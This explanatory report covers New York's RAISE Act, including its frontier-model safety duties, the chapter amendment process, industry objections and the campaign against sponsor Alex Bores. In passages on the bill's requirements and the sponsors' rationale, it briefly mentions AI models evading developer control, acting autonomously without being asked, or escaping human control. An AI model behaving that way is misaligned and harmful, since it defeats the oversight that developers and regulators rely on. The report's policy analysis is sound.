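# Industry opposition to New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores

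## What did the RAISE Act require, and how does a bill become law in New York?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes safety and reporting duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies, investors and trade groups lobbied and advertised against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of a milder California law. A political committee with money from AI investors and executives then spent about $8 million against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the bill.

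### The sponsors and their reasons

Before sponsoring the bill, Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, spent several years as a data scientist at the data-analysis company Palantir. He then worked at startups, one of which used AI models to help banks fight money laundering, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He holds a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had already fought social media companies over a law to protect children online.

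Their case for the bill began with promises that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. Bores told Transformer that the companies had not lived up to the spirit of those commitments and were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards, which report a model's risks and test results. No law required them to do better, and a company with quarterly targets to meet or money to raise has a strong reason to take shortcuts. Bores called this a potential market failure and wanted the state to set a minimum standard, so that every large developer would know its rivals had to meet it too. Gounardes (2025) made the same argument about voluntary safety plans in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. He also raised a more immediate worry, quoting OpenAI's own assessment that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices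 reproduce a known biological threat.

Transformer names no company or model in its account of the charge about skipped checks, so the charge is hard to test. The legislature later adopted a softer version of it. In the findings that open the 2026 rewrite, the legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily adopting safety frameworks but adds that not all developers publish consistent or sufficient information.

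The bill went through several drafts before anyone voted on it. Bores said in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, took their edits, and circulated another in December. The published bill followed in March 2025, with amendments in May and June. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores's original memo set out four requirements: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, do not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The third-party review and the employee protection were dropped before the final vote. Bores's office explained that New York labor law already covered most of the conduct the whistleblower provision addressed.

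### The June 2025 text

The remaining text, the final print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is only five pages long, and much of its force comes from its definitions.

The term "frontier model" usually refers to one of the most capable AI models. The bill defined it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers had to calculate that cost from average published US cloud prices, so a company could not fall below the threshold by training on its own cheaper hardware. The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. The bill covered any frontier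 model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the company was located.

The bill also counted a distilled version of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that it ends up with similar capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Without this rule, a company could have distilled its frontier model into a cheap copy and released the copy outside the law. A startup with a $6 million distilled model would have trained a frontier model under the bill, but it would not have been regulated, because it would have fallen far short of the $100 million in total spending that made a developer "large".

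All the duties referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or most other everyday complaints about AI.

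Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and put into practice a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe the company's cybersecurity and its protections against critical harm, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance. It also had to describe in detail how the company would test whether the model could be misused or could evade control. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and send that version to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, officials could see a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, review the protocol every year, and avoid false or materially misleading statements in any of these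 documents.

The most contentious clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban did not depend on the developer's own conclusions, so the attorney general could have argued that a release was unreasonably dangerous even if the company's tests had found no such risk. Transformer and MultiState both describe the ban more narrowly, as applying when a company's own assessment found such a risk. "Deploy" covered release to customers and the company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill never defined "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", a difficulty common to many laws.

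Developers also had to report each "safety incident" to the same two state bodies within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. Critical harm itself counted, of course. So did four lesser kinds of event, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested
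- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves)
- a critical failure of the company's controls
- unauthorized use of the model

The report itself could be brief: a date, the reason the event qualified, and a short plain statement of what had happened.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which gave private citizens no right to sue. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, and could ask a court to order a company to comply.

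### From the legislature's vote to the governor's signature

The New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014) contains the constitutional rule. Once both houses pass a bill, it goes to the governor, who signs it or returns it with objections. Two-thirds of the members elected to each house can override that veto. If the governor does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law. After the legislature's final adjournment, however, a bill dies unless the governor approves it within thirty days, an outcome known as a pocket veto.

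The legislature passes many hundreds of bills a year, most of them by early June, and the governor's office does not want them all at once. In practice, the governor "calls up" bills in small batches under a long-standing informal agreement, as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany explains in *The Bill Passed*. Under Senate rules, a bill would go to the governor after 45 days, but the sponsor can ask to hold it and usually does. Meanwhile, the governor's staff consult supporters and opponents. Contentious bills go last, often in the final days of December.

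The delivery date also determines what happens if the governor does not act. A bill delivered by December 21 becomes law after ten days, while one delivered between December 22 and 31 is pocket vetoed after thirty. (Reinvent Albany doubts that the pocket veto is constitutional, because the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s.) The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, 2025, according to the log in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Excluding the one Sunday, her ten days ran to December 20. She could still veto the bill, but if she had done nothing, the June 2025 text would have become law unchanged. She signed the bill on December 19.

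Hochul was able to sign a bill she wanted changed by using a chapter amendment, a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on the first. Chapter amendments range from fixing a wrong cross-reference to reversing the point of the original bill. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* describes closed negotiations among the governor, the leaders of the two houses, the sponsors and their staffs. As far as the group knows, the resulting deals are informal and not legally binding, though it has never heard of one falling through. The Rockland County Business Journal describes the practice more favorably, as a way to repair details while keeping a bill's core goal intact. It also cites a 2024 analysis which found that Hochul amended about one in seven of the bills that reached her, roughly twice her predecessor's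 rate.

This process gives lobbyists a second chance. The RAISE Act passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 in June, but its opponents still had six months to lobby the governor, who could threaten a veto and then negotiate the wording in private. Reinvent Albany says a powerful interest might persuade a governor to gut a bill this way, and that governors like the method because it avoids the headlines a veto would bring. Supporters can lobby too, but they are in a weaker position because they already have the text they want and can only lose parts of it. The legislature could in theory override a veto, and 58 votes is far more than two-thirds of the Senate, but senators who voted for the bill in June would not necessarily defy the governor over it in December.

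The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the entire June article and replaced it. The Senate passed both versions 58 to 1, so it is hard to tell from the roll calls which one senators preferred. The original law stays in force until the governor signs the amendment. The June 2025 text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after signature, and Hochul signed the replacement on March 27. The stricter June text was therefore in effect, on paper, for about a week.

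### SB 53 and super PACs

The California law that served as the model is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk." That term is the counterpart of New York's "critical harm" and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to MultiState's comparison, SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York's June 2025 text, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which the New York bill by then did not, but it has no equivalent of New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

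Federal election law governed the campaign against Bores because he was running for Congress. The super PAC opposing him was Leading the Future, a network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on ads for or against candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. Its ads therefore count as "independent expenditures", which it must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

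### Timeline

- March 2025: Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on March 5, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on March 27.
- May 12, 2025: The sponsors condemned a plan by Republicans in Congress to bar states from regulating AI models for ten years. Their joint statement, in Gounardes (2025), *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, called the plan "abdication".
- June 12, 2025: The Senate passed the bill. The Assembly also passed it that month.
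- September 29, 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53.
- November 2025: Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.
- December 9, 2025: The RAISE Act reached Hochul's desk.
- December 11, 2025: President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
- December 19, 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act.
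- January to March 2026: Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment in early January. The Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.
- June 23, 2026: Lasher beat Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), as Strauss (2026) reported in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*.
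- September 21, 2026: Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office and said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.
- November 3, 2026: Lasher won the seat in the general election, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*.
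- November 10, 2026: The state opened its registration portal for large frontier developers, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
- November 17, 2026: Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as both the registration deadline and the day the amended law takes effect.

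## Why did industry groups oppose the bill, and do their objections fit its text?

The opponents all objected that, before any harm had occurred, the RAISE Act put duties on the companies that build AI models, when the state could instead punish the people who misuse them. They also raised objections about open models, startups, vague wording and the limits of state power. Some of these objections fit the text that the legislature passed in June 2025, but others concern clauses that lawmakers had already removed.

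### Who objected, and what they wanted

Nine signatories made the broadest case against the bill in a letter to the leaders of both houses on May 12, 2025, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Six were trade or advocacy groups for technology companies and startups, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The other three were from free-market policy groups: R Street, TechFreedom, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed as an individual. The signatories opposed any general regulation of models before release and preferred to enforce existing laws against harmful uses. The Reason Foundation, another free-market think tank, raised a constitutional objection in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, arguing that the act strengthened the executive at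 the expense of legislative oversight.

Large technology companies mainly wanted a single national rule. OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating their AI businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). By December, AI companies and startups were urging changes that would bring the bill closer to California's SB 53 as a fallback, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

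Venture investors disagreed about how strongly to oppose the bill. The California firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). A group of mostly New York investors, including partners at Union Square Ventures, instead asked the legislature to reconsider the audit and liability provisions and offered to help rewrite the bill. Their May 29 letter, copied to both sponsors, appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025).

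The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, spoke for open-source developers. Its members wanted to keep publishing model weights for anyone to download. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, claimed to speak for "Little Tech" and said the bill would favor large tech companies.

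### Objections to clauses that lawmakers had dropped

The bill changed while these letters were arriving. Open States, which tracks state legislation, dates the Assembly's amended versions to May 16 and June 9, and both houses voted on June 12. The nine signatories were therefore objecting to the original March version, which the New York State Senate still posts. It differed from the final text in several ways that mattered to them.

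| Subject | March 2025 print | Text that passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the developer's total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Contracts that shift liability to users | Void | No rule |
| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
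| Compute cost | All computing used in training a model | Only the final training run |
| Geographic reach | No stated limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The signatories complained that the fines grew with a company's spending on computing and with its headcount. They were right about computing, but the "headcount" fine was up to $10,000 for each employee whom a company punished for reporting a danger, so it did not depend on the size of the workforce. Lawmakers then replaced the fines based on a percentage of computing spending with flat caps, which favored the biggest spenders. The maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, but rose from about $5 million to $10 million for one that had spent just over $100 million.

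The investors objected mainly to the audits. They wrote that few qualified AI auditors existed, so a mandate would cause bottlenecks and give an untested profession power over product launches. That was a fair criticism of the bill as it stood on May 29. The State Senate's first amended print still contained the audits and the rule against shifting liability by contract, but the June 9 print had neither.

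Some opponents kept criticizing deleted clauses after the vote. On June 17, CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill partly because it would "eliminate the legal protections" that developers use to manage risk, which seems to refer to the deleted contract rule. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, criticized "perpetual audits" and the overriding of contracts. The article correctly gives the date the bill passed, but the version passed that day did not require audits.

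The R Street letter also warned that the bill might require official approval before a company could release a model. Months later, Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, repeated the idea in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, which described models that would "await government approval." Neither the March print nor the final text required this. Developers had to send their safety protocol to the state, but they did not have to wait for an answer.

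Chamber of Progress called the bill "rushed." The Transformer article *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* rejected the charge, noting that Transformer had been covering the proposal since January and that Bores had shown companies a draft the previous August. But the final wording was public for only three days before the vote.

### Responsibility for what other people do

The opponents' central argument was that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee or control every misuse. The nine signatories compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every car accident. Hedger (2025), in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, wrote for NetChoice that nobody sues a software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter on a word processor.

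Ebers made the argument more carefully. Companies that adapt a model or build it into a product know how people will use it, and they can disable its safety features or add new abilities. The European Union's AI Act therefore divides duties among several kinds of company, while New York's bill put them all on the developer. Ebers appealed to the law-and-economics principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

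Much of this objection does not fit the bill's text. The bill did not make a developer pay for damage that a criminal caused, and it gave victims no new right to sue. The attorney general could seek penalties only for breaching the bill's duties, such as by failing to publish a protocol or releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A developer that met those duties would have owed nothing under the act even after a catastrophe, though it could still have faced ordinary lawsuits. The final print from the New York State Senate also let a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible. Hedger's fraudulent letter would have fallen far below the bill's threshold for critical harm.

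A closer comparison is a rule that makes carmakers crash-test their cars. Gounardes made a similar comparison in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, saying the bill's opponents would not drive their own children at 150 miles an hour without a seatbelt or an airbag.

Ebers's point about cost is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some risks more than others. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, its developer is usually best placed to discover that before release. But a company that connects a model to a power grid may know far more about the danger than the developer does, and the bill imposed no requirements on that company unless it was also a large developer.

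### What counts as "reasonable"

NetChoice said companies could not safely interpret "unreasonable risk," "reasonable protections," or safeguards that "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. The final text used all three phrases and defined none of them. It also gave no protection to companies that followed a recognized industry standard, and it did not direct any agency to write detailed rules, so developers would have learned what the phrases meant through lawsuits brought by the attorney general.

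The objection that the bill's standard of reasonableness was vague holds up, particularly against the clause that barred unreasonably risky releases. A company could have made an honest judgment about a new model, published its reasoning, and still faced a claim for $10 million. Legislators write "reasonable" into many laws because they cannot list every precaution in advance, but courts can apply the word to drivers and doctors because they have a long record of earlier cases and settled professional practice to draw on. They had almost none for frontier models. The vagueness mattered less for the duties to publish a protocol and keep test records, which were fairly concrete.

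The American Innovators Network also called the definition of "critical harm" vague, in a petition titled *Stop the RAISE Act*. This objection is weaker, because the definition included numerical thresholds and specified two ways the harm could occur.

NetChoice also raised a constitutional objection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had found in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that California compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their own websites, so the state could not treat the requirement as ordinary business regulation. NetChoice argued that requiring a published safety protocol raised the same problem. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal courts in California but not courts in New York, so the argument would have had more immediate force against SB 53, the California law that much of the industry came to prefer.

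### Open-weight models

On June 10, 2025, a day after the final print appeared, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. A company that publishes its model's weights can't watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, and anyone with enough skill can strip out the safeguards. A duty to prevent misuse is therefore much harder for an open developer to meet. The alliance predicted that developers would forbid New York companies to use their models, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or fall behind.

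The bill's text did not prohibit open release, and two provisions made it easier. The cybersecurity duty covered only models "within the large developer's control," which on a natural reading excludes copies that others had downloaded. The duty to report an incident began only when the developer learned of it or had enough facts to believe it had happened, so the bill did not require a company to monitor other people's computers.

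The release ban posed the real difficulty for developers of open models. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests and added a filter to block any it fails to refuse. If the model is closed, the developer could argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. If it is open, users could remove the filter, so the developer might have to withhold the weights. The bill also required developers to test whether outsiders could modify a model in ways that made it more dangerous. "De facto ban" is too strong for open models in general, but it may be accurate for those that are dangerous without their safeguards, which supporters would presumably say the bill is meant to block.

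A developer whose license barred New Yorkers from using its model might still have been subject to the bill. The bill applied to any frontier model "operating" in the state and did not specify who had to be operating it. Read literally, it could have covered the model if even one New Yorker ignored the license.

### Training compute as a measure of risk

The AI Alliance's other main objection was to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, which it called an arbitrary number and "a bad proxy for actual risk." Training becomes more efficient every year, so developers can build equally capable models with less computation, and the alliance noted that small models already competed with the largest.

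This criticism is sound. The requirement that training also cost more than $100 million made the problem worse, because a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have escaped the law. The bill's rule on distilled models closed only part of this gap, since it did not cover models that were cheap to train because of better algorithms or data. The exemption for academic research had a similar flaw, as the R Street signatories pointed out when they asked why dangerous models should be exempt at all. The exemption depended on who had trained the model and why, regardless of its abilities.

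The case for the threshold is practical, because a company knows what it has spent before it releases anything. A rule based on dangerous abilities would require testing every model, including those of small firms, to find out which ones the law covered. Bores defended the cost threshold on these grounds, saying that it confined the bill to a very small group of companies with ample resources. The flaw in the measure therefore supports a broader law at least as much as it supports no law. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure, so the companies that wanted New York to copy California were accepting the same proxy.

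### Startups

Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The R Street letter said that compliance costs would fall hardest on new model developers and noted that the state has more than 2,000 AI startups. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, warned that the RAISE Act and other bills passed that month would burden startups in particular.

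The $100 million threshold weakens all of these claims. The American Innovators Network tried to answer this in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a page of "myths" and "facts," which stated that the threshold counted spending "over the entire life of a company," including all the research behind a model, so every startup would eventually cross it. The claim about the company's entire life is partly true, because the $100 million total had no time limit. But the total included only the final training runs of frontier models. Research, failed experiments, salaries and smaller models did not count, so a startup could operate for decades without adding to the total. A firm that made only distilled models at $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to become a large developer.

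The network added that more efficient training would bring smaller organizations over the threshold. The opposite is more likely, because greater efficiency lowers the cost of a given amount of training. The AI Alliance's expectation that powerful models would fall below the threshold was more plausible.

Suppose a ten-person company in Brooklyn had downloaded an open-weight model, spent $200,000 adapting it to read insurance claims, and sold the result to insurers. The June 2025 text would not have required it to write a protocol, keep test records, report incidents or do anything else, because it had not spent $100 million training frontier models. The only other way to become a large developer was to acquire the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model from a seller who kept none, and an ordinary open license does not transfer those rights. The National Law Review likewise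 explained that the bill did not hold companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model.

The company that trained the open model would have owed all the duties of a large developer if it met the thresholds, including the safety protocol, the release ban and incident reports. It would have had to test for dangerous abilities that outsiders might add by modifying the model. It would also have had to keep its records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, which could mean indefinitely for weights that anyone can copy. If one of the startup's customers used the insurance tool in a mass killing, the attorney general could have attributed the harm to the model's developer only by meeting the three-part test for misuse by others.

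The Brooklyn startup could still have suffered indirectly. If the developer had kept its next model closed to avoid the risk of a fine, the startup would have had to pay for access or use an older model. The AI Alliance made this argument, which is the best version of the startup objection. But it is a prediction about how a few large developers would respond, and the alliance's letter named no developer that had said it would stop releasing models.

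Other warnings did not fit the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network's memo of opposition covered three AI bills, and Route Fifty reported that the memo's worst-case scenarios included teachers and domestic violence workers facing legal trouble for using AI. The RAISE Act imposed no duties on such users. Alessi similarly claimed in *New York needs balance in AI* that the act burdened small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI, but it regulated deployment only by large developers.

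### One state and the national patchwork

The R Street signatories objected that New York would become "a de facto national regulator." Lawmakers later added a geographic limit, but it did little to address this objection because nearly every commercial model operates in New York in some sense. MultiState, which had no stake in the outcome, also concluded in its legislative analysis *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) that the word "operating" would create a national standard in practice. The objection is accurate, though it applies to most state rules for products sold online.

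The patchwork argument builds on this. If each state writes its own rules, a developer has to follow fifty sets, some of which may conflict. NetChoice predicted a "compliance nightmare," and the American Innovators Network argued that the Constitution gives Congress the leading role in regulating interstate commerce. For frontier models, the patchwork was largely a forecast in June 2025, because New York would have been the first state to require such safety plans. But the concern was plausible, since MultiState was tracking 1,054 AI bills across the 50 states that year.

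The objection became more concrete in September, when California enacted SB 53. A company covered by both laws would have had two reporting deadlines and two definitions of disaster. It could usually have met both by following the stricter rule, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The added burden would have been mainly duplicate paperwork and legal advice, except for New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which California's law lacked.

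The sponsors did not dispute that a federal law would be better. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress seemed unable to pass one, and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists." Their reply was stronger because lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were reportedly supporting the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

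Alignment with California satisfied some of those who had made the patchwork argument. In *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, Samuels praised the coordination between the two states. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but said the law still added to "a growing patchwork." In June 2026, guests at a roundtable sponsored by the network again called for a national standard, Axios (2026) reported.

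### Whether anyone had shown a need

The R Street signatories said a sweeping new law should have a clear goal, a policy rationale and evidence that its benefits would exceed its costs. They said the RAISE Act fell short on all three. Chamber of Progress later told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency." The American Innovators Network called the harms hypothetical and said existing criminal and consumer protection laws already applied to AI.

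The sponsors answered by citing warnings from experts and from the industry itself. In a statement on the New York State Senate site on the day of the vote, Gounardes cited the International AI Safety Report, in which experts had warned that near-future systems might enable biological attacks or escape human control. The following month, he and Bores pointed to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant." Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode argued in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that legislators had waited too long to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

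Neither side had strong evidence. The June statement listed actual misuse, such as surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, but most of these cases would have fallen outside the bill's definition of critical harm. For the disasters the bill did address, the sponsors had forecasts and the companies' own test results. The opponents were right that nobody had produced a full comparison of costs and benefits. Probably nobody could have, because the harms would be rare and enormous, and there would be no clear example to study until a catastrophe had happened.

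The opponents' claims about cost were also inconsistent. The American Innovators Network said the bill duplicated existing work because many developers already followed internal safety protocols. If so, compliance should have been fairly cheap for those companies, but on the same page the group described it as a crushing burden.

### Where the AI companies stood

Anthropic took no official position when the bill passed, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticized it on X. Clark wrote that key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that 72 hours was too little time to report a "safety incident" when the term was so loosely defined. He also wrote that companies might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted, and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. He wanted state bills to focus narrowly on transparency,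 though ideally he wanted a single national rule.

Bores called parts of the industry's criticism misleading. He noted that the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on final training runs, that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks. He added that guaranteeing companies a chance to fix violations before facing penalties would make the law ineffective. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* quotes Gounardes as saying that the criticism "misses the mark."

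The bill's text partly supports Bores on the fines, since it tied penalties to the severity of the violation. Clark's worry about smaller companies makes sense only if "smaller" means smaller than Google. Transformer gave the plausible example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to be training large models without earning revenue. A $10 million penalty would matter much more to such a company than to a large, established one.

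OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when TechCrunch asked about the bill in June. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill." Google was represented in the debate by Chamber of Progress, of which it is a member, and Meta by the AI Alliance. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

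OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version that Hochul signed in December. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction," according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic's Sarah Heck also stressed that two of the largest states now had AI transparency laws, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports. Both companies were responding to the agreed rewrite, which was modeled on California's law, so their statements don't show support for the June 2025 text.

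## How did opponents lobby and advertise against the bill?

Before both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, opponents lobbied legislators to drop or narrow it. They then asked Governor Hochul to veto it and paid for ads, petitions and text messages urging New Yorkers to ask her for a veto too.

### Two rounds of changes before the vote

Bores told Transformer that when he circulated drafts of the bill in 2024, some groups offered "very substantive engagement," while others sent no comments and were later among the loudest of those paying to defeat it. He singled out California venture capital groups, which he said had chosen not to exchange "real red lines," or marked-up edits to the text.

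This is Bores's account alone, and he named no firm. The bill put duties on developers rather than their investors, so venture firms may have paid less attention to an unpublished draft. The mostly New York investors who wrote to the legislature on May 29 did offer to help rewrite the bill, but by then the vote was two weeks away.

Lawmakers revised the published bill twice. They made most of the large deletions in the second revision, on June 9, according to the three versions on the New York State Senate's website.

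| Provision | March 2025 | First amended print | Final print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Included | Included, with more notice to staff | Dropped |
| Safety plan before a new developer starts training | Published and sent to the attorney general | Sent to homeland security officials only | Dropped |
| Fines | Percentage of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | Same caps, scaled to severity |
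| Joint liability for related companies | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million |
| Crimes by the model itself | "Limited" human intervention | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |

The duty to plan before training applied to a company whose next training run would make it a large developer. Without that duty, a first-time developer could finish training a powerful model before writing any safety plan, because the final text required a plan only before deployment. The clause on related companies would have let a court hold them jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

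A smaller edit further weakened outside scrutiny. The first two versions required a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The final text required only that the plan "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. With the audits also removed, the attorney general would have had to judge compliance from vaguer documents.

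Several changes to the bill matched what opponents had asked for. Lawmakers replaced the percentage fines with flat caps four days after the trade groups' letter of May 12, and they removed the audits and several liability rules eleven days after the investors' letter. The timing suggests that lawmakers were responding to these letters. However, the printed versions of the bill do not show who asked for each deletion, and developers had been sending Bores comments since the previous year.

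Other edits made the bill stricter. The State Senate's first amended print added a duty to test whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user, and removed an exemption for work that would conflict with a federal contract. The final print made critical harm itself a reportable incident, which the earlier definitions had left out. It also put the attorney general back on the list of officials who received safety plans and incident reports.

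### The last month in the legislature

Trade groups stepped up their lobbying with about a month left in the session, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). On June 3, CCIA (2025) asked Assembly leaders to hold the bill for the rest of the session, which would have delayed it until at least January 2026 without any legislator having to vote against an AI safety bill.

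The American Innovators Network planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, Route Fifty reported. The network also posted an online petition against all three bills.

Opponents struggled to keep up with changes to the bill. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, opposed the first amended version in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). The memorandum is dated June 9, the day lawmakers replaced that version with the final one.

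On June 13, the day after the vote, Bores wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators to rally opposition to the bill, according to the National Law Review.

The sponsors responded partly by attacking their opponents. Bores told Route Fifty that New Yorkers should not take tech advice from Andreessen Horowitz, citing one of the firm's hires, and Gounardes said that the biggest voices in tech had bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign. Neither remark concerned the bill's text, though the second probably helped in a legislature that Democrats control.

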